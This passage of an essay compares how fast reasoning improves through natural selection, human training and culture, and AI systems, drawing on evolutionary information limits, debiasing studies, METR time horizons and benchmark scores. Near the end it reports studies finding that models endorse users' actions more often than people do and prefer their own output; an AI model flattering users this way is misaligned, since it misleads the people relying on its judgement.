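Worden objects that MacKay never properly defined information. He has a point about the early generations, because a position that is right 60 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50, holds only about 0.03 of a bit. But by the end of the model, 10,000 yes-or-no positions are settled, and together they hold 10,000 bits.

By Worden's measure, the same population may have gained only about eight. If the total score is the only observable trait, his measure includes the fall in the score's spread from 50 to zero, but not the score's rise from 5,000 to 10,000. The two men's measures could therefore give speeds more than a thousandfold apart for the same evolution.

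Worden and MacKay also disagree about biology. Worden thinks it absurd to add up the effects of genes, because a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. This is a good objection to using the model for new organs, but a weaker one where the organs already work and animals differ in small ways. If each right position multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding to it, the ranking would be unchanged and the same half would die. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that many traits depend on large numbers of variants with small effects. I find it harder to accept MacKay's cull, which always removes exactly the less fit half and never kills a fitter animal by accident.

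MacKay objected that in Worden's model, an animal's genes fix its chance of having young regardless of its competitors. Worden calls this objection a red herring, but the model's assumption resembles the one Ewens corrected in Haldane's argument. An animal that lacks hundreds of good variants can still have plenty of young if its competitors lack more.

### How much selection can maintain

Selection also has to remove harmful copying errors. In 2007, Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much genetic information it could protect from them. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. On average, each harmful mutation eventually causes one death, however mild its effect, because a milder one spreads to more animals before it kills. Yudkowsky combined these figures with a limit of one bit per generation and concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful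 letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

Yudkowsky's own computer simulation contradicted his argument that the human genome can contain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* traces the failure to the assumption that one death removes only one mutation. Suppose the average animal has 10,000 harmful mutations. With random mating, the number varies by about 100 from one animal to another, so if the half with the most mutations dies, the average falls by about 100. Such selection could keep up with about 100 new harmful mutations per animal in each generation. Halving the mutation rate would let it maintain four times as much information. The argument for the 25-megabyte limit therefore fails, but this doesn't show that the human genome exceeds it.

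### A limit that grows with the population

Hledík and colleagues offer the most general result. They measure the information that selection supplies by comparing where a population is likely to end up under selection with where it would likely end up through mutation and chance alone. The measure is the divergence between these two probability distributions, which Lo and Zhao also use for growth regret. If selection completely determines n letters of DNA, it has supplied 2n bits, because each letter is one of four. A letter that selection makes only slightly more likely adds a small fraction of a bit.

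For a sexual species in which selection acts on both parents, they prove that

information gained per generation ≤ 2 × N × C

N is the population size, and C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally animals reproduce. C is the average of w·log₂(w), where w is an animal's expected number of young divided by the population's average. If half the animals have all the young, C is 1, and if one in eight do, it is 3. Kimura and Worden had in effect taken C as the limit. For a population of 10,000, the new limit is 20,000 times higher.

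Selection can transmit more information per generation when it is spread thinly across many genes. *Selection As Noisy Channel* treats a population as a noisy telephone line, with chance survival as the noise, and gives its rough capacity as ½·log₂(1 + R) bits per generation, where R is the population size times the variance in the logarithm of fitness. For 10,000 animals with a variance of 0.04, R is 400 and the capacity is 4.3 bits. If the same variance is divided equally among 10,000 independent genes and each is treated as a separate line, the capacity is only 0.028 bits per gene but 283 bits in total.

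Selection can maintain information across many genes even when it can't reliably keep the better version of any one of them. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, selection on 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits of information at a cost of selection of only 0.0012 per generation, although the better version of each gene was present only about two-thirds of the time.

Populations usually gain less than the limit allows. Strong selection is wasteful, and changes in the environment can reverse earlier gains.

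### Since the split from chimpanzees

Nelson estimates that no more than 500,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Six or seven million years at 25 years per generation would be about half that, so the totals below are generous. The human genome has about three billion letters, which could hold six billion bits.

| Result | What it counts | Main assumptions | Limit per generation | Total over 500,000 generations |
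|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | Replacements of one variant by another | Selective deaths take at most a tenth of the population | 1/300 of a replacement | About 1,700 replacements |
| Worden | Narrowing of observable traits | Genes fix the chance of survival; 16 young per pair | 3 bits | 1.5 million bits, 0.025% of the genome |
| MacKay, mutation alone | Positions set right | Effects add up; the less fit half dies | About 1 bit | 500,000 bits, 0.008% |
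| MacKay, with recombination | Positions set right | Effects add up; the less fit half dies | About 77,000 bits | More than the whole genome |
| Hledík and colleagues | Departure from what chance would produce | 10,000 breeding animals; C of 0.03 | 600 bits | 300 million bits, 5% |

Sixteen young per pair is far too many for an ape. With six, Worden's limit falls to 1.6 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues calculate that their limit would let selection specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they think it unlikely that selection specified that much.

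People and chimpanzees differ at about 30 million letters of DNA, so each lineage has changed about 15 million, or half a per cent of its genome. Many of those changes were probably neutral. The two highest limits allow far more change than this, so they can't explain why our ancestors' minds improved at the pace they did.

Nelson asks whether a few thousand adaptive replacements could account for the differences between the species, and considers the dilemma unresolved. He relies partly on calculations by Walter ReMine, whose papers Matheson and colleagues refer to as "creation science". Even an accurate count of replacements wouldn't settle his question, because it wouldn't measure how much effect each one had.

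### Why bits don't measure reasoning

For the same reason, none of these limits can be converted into a rate of improvement in reasoning. Changes to eye colour and memory count equally. A single change that made the cells that produce brain cells divide once more before stopping could roughly double the number of brain cells. A species can even gain bits by losing an ability. If a cave-dwelling population goes from half blind to entirely blind, Worden's measure rises by one bit.

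Most of what a person knows was never in the genome. In *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, Krakauer (2011) argues that error repair limits how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome, and that evolved learning can overcome this limit. A few genetic changes that help an animal learn may therefore let it gain far more knowledge than the changes themselves contain. Pope's critique relies on the same gap between what brains learn and what genes transmit.

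### What the growth of the brain can tell us

Fossil skulls give a more direct record, though only of brain size. The brain of *Australopithecus* was about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago. That of *Homo erectus* was about 950 a million years ago, and people today have about 1,350. Brain volume grew by a little over 40 per cent per million years in both periods.

Brain size increased extremely slowly during human evolution, by about a thousandth of one per cent per generation. Brain sizes among people today typically differ from the average by about 10 per cent, some ten thousand times as much. A breeder selecting for bigger brains could have produced them far sooner, so a limit on the speed of selection probably doesn't explain the slow growth. More likely, a bigger brain gave only a slight overall advantage, because it uses a lot of food, makes birth harder and needs a long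 childhood.

The growth of human ancestors' brains over three million years gives some support to Yudkowsky's argument that better minds did not become exponentially harder to reach. For brains to keep growing, individuals with slightly bigger ones must have left more surviving young, at least for long stretches. But selection depends on how well an animal does compared with its rivals. If people competed to outwit one another, bigger brains could have remained an advantage even while each increase added less to anyone's ability to solve problems. Tools, cooking and language may also have made brains more useful or easier to feed, in which case the returns rose for reasons outside the brain. Other apes had nothing like this growth over the same period, so the evidence comes from the one ape lineage in which much bigger brains were an advantage.

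Brain size is a poor measure of reasoning, since Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. Worden argues that the human brain is mostly a bigger primate brain with very little new design. He estimates that selection can add at most a tenth of a bit of design information to the brain per generation, or ten million bits over the 100 million generations since animals first had complex brains. He counts 10,000 generations in the last two million years, but that would make each one 200 years long. At 25 years each, there were 80,000 generations, enough for 8,000 bits, or less than 0.1% of the total. This would suggest that human evolution mostly enlarged the brain rather than redesigning it. But the figure depends on Worden's disputed limit, and a small change in design might still have mattered a lot.

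### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities selection could produce in a reasonable time. In his theory of evolvability, published in 2009, a genome encodes a rule r that answers +1 or −1 to each situation x, and an ideal rule f always gives the best answer. An organism's performance is the average of r(x)·f(x) over the situations it meets. It is 1 if the organism is always right, 0 if it does no better than guessing, and −1 if it is always wrong.

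In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a limited number of situations. If any mutants perform clearly better than their parent, one of them founds the next generation. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about as well as the parent founds it. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to ideal performance without the number of generations, mutants or situations growing exponentially as the rules get longer.

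This is learning with most of the feedback missing. A student who gets an exam back can see which answers were wrong, but selection acts only on the total mark. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable rules are exactly those a learner could find by asking only how well each candidate agrees with the ideal on average. So the rules that can evolve in this model are only some of the rules that can be learned.

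The restriction does little harm when a partly right rule scores better than a wrong one. Valiant showed that rules such as "respond when signals A, D and F are all present" are evolvable if the signals occur at random. But suppose there are 100 switches, each on or off at random, and the right response depends on whether the number of switches that are on in some hidden group is odd or even. An organism that has the group right except for one switch is correct exactly half the time, no better than one that has it completely wrong. Selection therefore can't favor groups that are nearly right, and there are about 10³⁰ groups to try. A learner who sees individual cases with their answers can treat each one as an equation and solve for the group, which takes little more than 100 cases and about a million simple steps.

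In 2011, Varun Kanade added recombination, the mixing of genes through sex, to the model. He found that it could exponentially reduce the number of generations needed for certain rules, including ones like the three-signal example, though it needed larger populations. His result agrees with MacKay's about the value of recombination but does not depend on MacKay's assumption that fitness is a sum.

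Few animals need to count switches, so the example exaggerates how much the restriction matters in nature. The usual way of training a neural network also does badly on large problems of this kind, because a nearly correct answer barely changes the average error, so the example doesn't cleanly separate evolution from AI. A learner that can examine a single mistake and work out what caused it has an advantage over both.

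## How fast people and societies have corrected their reasoning

People can work out what caused a single mistake, but they rarely do so unprompted. Psychologists have spent half a century trying to train people to avoid common errors, and their experiments are the most direct measurements of how fast one person's reasoning can improve.

Most of these studies report an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). With an effect size of 1, the average trained person does better than about 84 per cent of untrained people, compared with 58 per cent for an effect size of 0.2.

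### An hour of training

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues ran two experiments for an American intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned people to watch a half-hour video or play a computer game for about an hour. The training was completed by 243 people in the first experiment and 238 in the second. In one game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes choices that are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. After each level, the player sees how biased those choices were and practises on new problems.

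Right after the game, bias scores were 46 per cent lower in one experiment and 32 per cent lower in the other. Two or three months later they were still 35 and 24 per cent lower, so about three-quarters of the gain had lasted. The effect sizes were about 1.7 at first and 1.1 later. The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise and name the biases but reduced bias less in both experiments, which suggests that knowing about an error isn't enough to stop people from making it.

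These effect sizes probably overstate the gain. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test again. At least some of the figures also divide the average gain by the spread in people's gains rather than the spread in their scores, which makes them hard to compare with other studies.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, later tested whether the game helps when nobody mentions bias. They offered it to business students in Paris. Some students played before, and others after, an ordinary class in which they had to decide whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day. The case was modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures at which they hadn't. Students had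 to compare the two to see that failure was nearly certain.

Of the 108 untrained students, 72 per cent chose to race, compared with 59 per cent of the 182 trained students. This is a relative fall of 19 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 29. Students picked their own training dates, so the keener ones may have trained first. But the gap was larger, 73 against 48 per cent, among the 94 who trained within three days of the case. It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Of the 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63 per cent chose to race. That is nine points below the untrained students, but a group that small could differ by that much through chance.

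### Sixty per cent or sixty-two

Forecasting is a stricter test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a university team, competed in four yearly tournaments on questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive either less than an hour of training or none (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*).

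One lesson was to start with how often something happens in similar cases, known as a reference class. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues counted such weapons in only about 13 per cent of countries, or 17 per cent of those in the Middle East. They found no record that the analysts had considered a starting figure like this, though good evidence can justify an estimate far from it.

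The tournaments used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so a perfect score is zero. A forecaster who gives 60 per cent to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)², or 0.32. Training improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent. Improving a score of 0.32 by 10 per cent would take a forecast of about 62 per cent instead of 60. The gain is small, but the evidence for it is unusually good, because forecasters were randomly assigned to training and the gain appeared in all four tournaments.

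### Whether courses change everyday judgement

Training in formal logic seems to transfer poorly. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Testing the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other" requires turning over the A and the 7, but most people choose the A and the 4. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and colleagues found that a semester of logic raised students' scores on such problems by only about 3 percentage points.

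Statistics courses do better. In another study from 1986, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues telephoned students at the start or end of a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport. They asked, for example, why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second season. One good answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, which seldom repeats (regression to the mean). *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) puts the effect of the course on such answers at between 0.26 and 0.48. But even expert skill may not carry over to other subjects. Morewedge and colleagues cite findings that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

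Bishop and colleagues also tested a semester-long critical thinking class, with 113 students in the class and 284 in other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, then gave students harder ones for the rest of the term. One rule was to ignore sunk costs, which are money or effort that can't be recovered. The students rated how strongly a sunk cost supported a decision, from 1 (no reason at all, the right answer) to 7. Among those who also answered 16 months later, the trained students' average rating went from 4.8 before the class to 1.5 at the end and 1.9 at the follow-up. The other students' average went from 5.6 to 5.4 to 4.2. On inferring causes from correlations, the trained students had lost about half their gain by the follow-up.

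The follow-up effect sizes of 0.83 to 1.06 are very large for this field, but only 94 students replied, 28 of them from the class. Students chose their own courses, each test had one question per rule, and one of the researchers taught the class. The study gives good reason to think that long practice works better than a single session, but not a reliable estimate of how much better.

The best overall estimate is much lower. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the typical trained student ahead of about 60 per cent of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result, so even this estimate may be too high.

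We know less about whether such gains last or carry over to new situations. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 adequate studies of whether the effects of training last two weeks or more, and only one study of transfer. Among the more encouraging results since then, *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports that school pupils trained not to see causes where there were none still did better six months later on a task the lessons had not covered.

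### Rising test scores

Whole populations have also become better at some kinds of reasoning without any such training. Publishers of intelligence tests reset the average score to 100 with each new edition, which hides any rise. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn found a rise by comparing the same people's scores on old and new editions. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek analysed results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that scores had risen about 2.8 points a decade since 1909.

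The Flynn effect is a rise in IQ scores of about a fifth of a standard deviation per decade, slightly less than the average effect of a debiasing course. Such a course takes far less time but improves only a few kinds of judgement, whereas the Flynn effect appears in most parts of an intelligence test.

The trend implies that the average person in 1910 would score about 70 today, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn didn't think the average person then was intellectually disabled. He thought schooling and modern work had since taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the snowy far north are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears were there, some would talk only about bears they had seen. If Flynn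 is right, people learned a better method of reasoning without any improvement in their brains. Others attribute more of the rise to familiarity with tests. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that scores from different generations don't measure quite the same abilities, so the rise can't simply be a rise in general intelligence.

The rise in IQ scores has stopped or reversed in several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. Among Norwegian conscripts, scores peaked with men born around 1975. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, which suggests an environmental cause rather than a change in which families had more children.

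Higher test scores don't remove all biases. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that high ability isn't enough to prevent overconfidence or hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen.

### Why one person improves slowly

Part of the explanation may be how slowly people process information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human perception, thought and action all run at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist types ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. In one memory contest, the record holder learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, so he took in roughly 18 bits per second.

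Their examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough centre. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. This is higher than the typist's rate mainly because it discounts much less of what a listener can predict from context. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep us upright. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include most deliberate correction of one's own reasoning.

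At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for 100 years would take in less than four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

But slow intake can't be the main reason debiasing takes so long. "Ignore sunk costs" is 17 characters, so by the typist's measure a student could take it in within two seconds. Yet Bishop and colleagues' students spent a semester practising it and a few other rules. The researchers suspect that people often already accept the right rule but fail to notice when it applies.

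People have trouble noticing such failures because they have little access to their own mental processes. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. A person who doesn't know what caused a choice can't correct the cause, and may correct something else.

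Any corrections a person makes to their reasoning are lost when they die unless someone else has learned them. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) explains why one brain can't pass its connections on to another. The strength of each connection makes sense only in combination with a huge number of others, which differ from brain to brain. So a teacher has to give examples, and the student's brain has to find its own way of producing the same answers.

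### How culture gets people out of dead ends

Bengio, a computer scientist, compares individual learning to a ball rolling downhill, where height stands for error. The brain changes through many small adjustments, each of which tends to reduce its errors. Eventually the ball may settle in a local minimum, a hollow that is not the lowest point in the landscape. The learner then stops improving because no small adjustment reduces error further, although a much better way of thinking exists.

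Bengio based the idea on experiments with artificial neural networks. Networks that started from different random settings never reached the same solution. Training each layer separately first gave the networks hints about useful intermediate concepts and led to much better solutions, which no random start had reached. Bengio suggests that teachers and language give people similar hints. A child who hears adults call both beetles and ants "insects" gets a hint about a category that might otherwise take a long time to discover.

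People in a culture also search from many starting points at once. A thousand people searching separately can be at most about a thousand times as fast as one, but combining ideas can help far more. If a solution has ten parts with ten options each, there are ten billion combinations, but people who can judge each part separately need to try only 100 options. Bengio concedes that ideas are rarely so independent. Scientists come closer than most people to judging each idea separately because they can set aside who had it, by repeating an experiment or reviewing a paper without knowing who wrote it.

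The theory is plausible but largely untested, and part of its evidence has weakened because engineers have since learned to train much deeper networks without layer-by-layer hints. Local minima may therefore be less of an obstacle than they seemed in 2012. Culture can also stop people from improving their ideas, as in the static societies that Deutsch describes. Culture can improve reasoning only if people have ways to find out which of their inherited ideas are wrong.

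### How long the methods took

Writing, which began in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago, lets people check a calculation after the person who made it has gone. By about 300 BC, Greek mathematicians were writing proofs in which a reader could reject a conclusion by finding one bad step.

Probability theory took much longer, although people had gambled with dice for thousands of years. In 1494 the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli proposed that two players who have to abandon a game should divide the stakes in proportion to the rounds each has won. Suppose the first to win three rounds takes everything, and one player leads by two rounds to one. Pacioli's rule gives the leader two-thirds. But the other player would have to win the next two rounds, and in a fair game the chance of that is a quarter, so the leader should get three-quarters. A student can now learn this method in an afternoon,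 but Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat only worked it out in 1654, 160 years after Pacioli's proposal.

Controlled trials spread even more slowly. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy didn't issue lemon juice routinely until 1795. In 1948, British researchers published the trial that made random assignment a model for medicine. They tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, and after six months 4 of the 55 patients who received it had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who did not receive it.

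Scientists have since found errors in how they use these methods. In 2015 a large group of psychologists published the results of repeating 100 published experiments. A statistically significant effect had appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies, but it appeared in only 36 per cent of the repeats. In medicine, some researchers had measured many outcomes and emphasised whichever looked best. Around 2000, researchers began to register their main outcome publicly before starting a trial. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that, among large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, but if it explains much of it, a simple change in procedure corrected a serious error within a few years.

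### Which human rate to use

Depending on the claim, a comparison with AI could use the rate at which an individual, the best-trained group, or science as a whole corrects its reasoning.

The best people available are a sensible standard for deciding whose judgement to trust on a particular task. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with people chosen for their outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells these people's forecasts, but it is right that a score from one date can't measure how fast people improve. Even so, training improved scores by only 6 to 11 per cent in the earlier tournaments,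 so it would be surprising if the same people had become much better in two years.

Claims about how fast an AI system learns what is already known should compare it with an individual student. A language model that learns probability theory from textbooks is doing what a student does in an afternoon. Mathematicians took from 1494 to 1654 to discover that theory, and dividing those 160 years by the length of a training run would treat the model as if it had made the discovery itself.

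The claim that AI will improve reasoning faster than people ever have is about finding new methods and unnoticed errors, so the fair comparison is with science as a whole. The comparison should use the rate of improvement since the seventeenth century, because an average over all of human history would include long periods when people had few reliable ways to test ideas. But science requires many people, and UNESCO counted the equivalent of almost nine million full-time researchers in 2018. At 10 bits per second each, together they could take in about 90 million bits per second, less than a good home internet connection can carry.

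## How fast AI systems have become better reasoners

The record for AI systems covers only a few years and consists mostly of tests of what they can do, on which they have improved extremely fast. Researchers have tested calibration, consistency and bias on far fewer models, and the results are much more uneven.

### The length of tasks

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent it then fits a curve to show how the chance of success, p, falls as the time t that a person needs goes up. In simplified form the curve is

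p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h and b are the fitted numbers. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. If b is 1, the agent reaches 80 per cent only on tasks a quarter as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50 per cent chance of success is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

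In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the gains mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, so some of the progress is in reasoning. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and found about the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year, respectively.

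| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026 Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months,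 or growing about tenfold a year.

The speed of growth is better established than the horizons. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. METR (2026) also found a statistical mistake, and correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. He could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

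A tenfold rise in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models made that easier gain between 2023 and early 2025, which probably accounts for some of the apparent acceleration but can't account for all of it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to about twelve in a year. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5.3 hours, the bottom of Cotra's interval, the horizon doubled every five months in this harder range.

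The bigger omission is ordinary work, since METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, where horizons also grew exponentially but from very different levels. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' tasks. At 80 per cent success, the horizons were about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, and the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

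Naam is right that a horizon of a week on METR's tasks doesn't mean that someone can hand over a week of their job. But his ratios are less informative than they look, because tasks that nobody could complete as described can greatly lower an 80 per cent horizon. If one task in five were like that, the horizon would be zero however good the model was. Other figures from OpenAI look better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, although they fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one specialised area. It also mentions researchers whose agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, a cost that time horizons don't include.

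### Exam scores

Scores on difficult exams have risen even more. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. The outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects expert-written questions from many disciplines. The best score on it was 8 per cent in early 2025, and Anthropic announced a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

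Percentages can't go above 100, so odds are a better measure of the rate of improvement. On Tier 4, the odds of solving a problem went from 19 to 1 against to about 41 to 1 in favour, a 770-fold rise in 14 months. On *Humanity's Last Exam* they rose 33-fold in 22 months. Reasoning did not improve at two such different speeds, since the rise in odds also depends on how much an exam's problems vary in difficulty. When the problems are all about equally hard for AI, a modest gain in ability takes a model from solving almost none to almost all, but the odds rise more slowly when difficulty varies widely.

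Both comparisons are also imperfect. Tier 4's problems changed between the two dates, and Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, which the models of early 2025 could not. Some of the answers on *Humanity's Last Exam* are probably wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of its chemistry and biology answers, so a perfect reasoner wouldn't get full marks. The gains are far too large to be explained by these flaws, but neither exam can show much further progress, and neither tests whether a model can choose worthwhile questions.

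In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on average than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

### The same performance with less computation

Another way to measure progress is to track how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, took 700 times less computation by 2026, or about 2.5 times less each year.

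They also collect other researchers' estimates of how much less computation a fixed level of performance needs each year:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|
| Initial training on text, small models | 1.5-fold |
| Initial training on text, largest models | 2.5-fold |
| Initial training on text, 2024 estimate | 3-fold |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold |

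After five years, a 2.5-fold yearly gain would cut the computation needed to reach the same training result by a factor of about 100, and a tenfold yearly gain would cut it by a factor of 100,000. The higher estimates are higher partly because they include the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and practises solving problems. But the companies have published little about the computation behind models since 2024, so the highest estimate is also among the least certain. The measure also covers only the computation needed to repeat an old result, so a company could improve greatly on it without producing a better reasoner than it already had.

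### Classic errors of judgement

Very few of these gains show whether a model's judgement is sound, because a model can do better by knowing more or making more attempts. Psychologists measure judgement more directly by giving models the tests that trick people.

Early progress was uneven. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave variations of such problems to successive OpenAI models. As the models grew, they gave the intuitive wrong answer more often, because the smallest ones couldn't interpret the question well enough to arrive at it. The ChatGPT models that followed mostly got the problems right.

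Yang Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that affect business decisions and found human-like biases in nearly half of the cases. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at problems that a formula can solve, but was more biased in some choices that depend on preference. R. Alexander Knipper and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.8 million answers from 45 models and found bias in between 18 and 57 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Models with more than 32 billion parameters had less bias in only about 40 per cent of cases.

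Some errors seem to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave people and models moral dilemmas, and reworded some so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards "no" either way, so their advice depended on the wording. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. One would expect this if users reward agreement and developers train models on users' ratings.

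These studies take a long time to appear, and nearly all the models in them are now out of date. The limited evidence on the newest models concerns their judgement in research. Hong found that they tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI tests for METR's own use. METR judged none of the designs good enough to use, but it rated Claude Opus 5.5's attempt "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below" it. This is progress, but METR has only a handful of such tasks and can't work out a rate of improvement from the grades.

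### Consistent preferences

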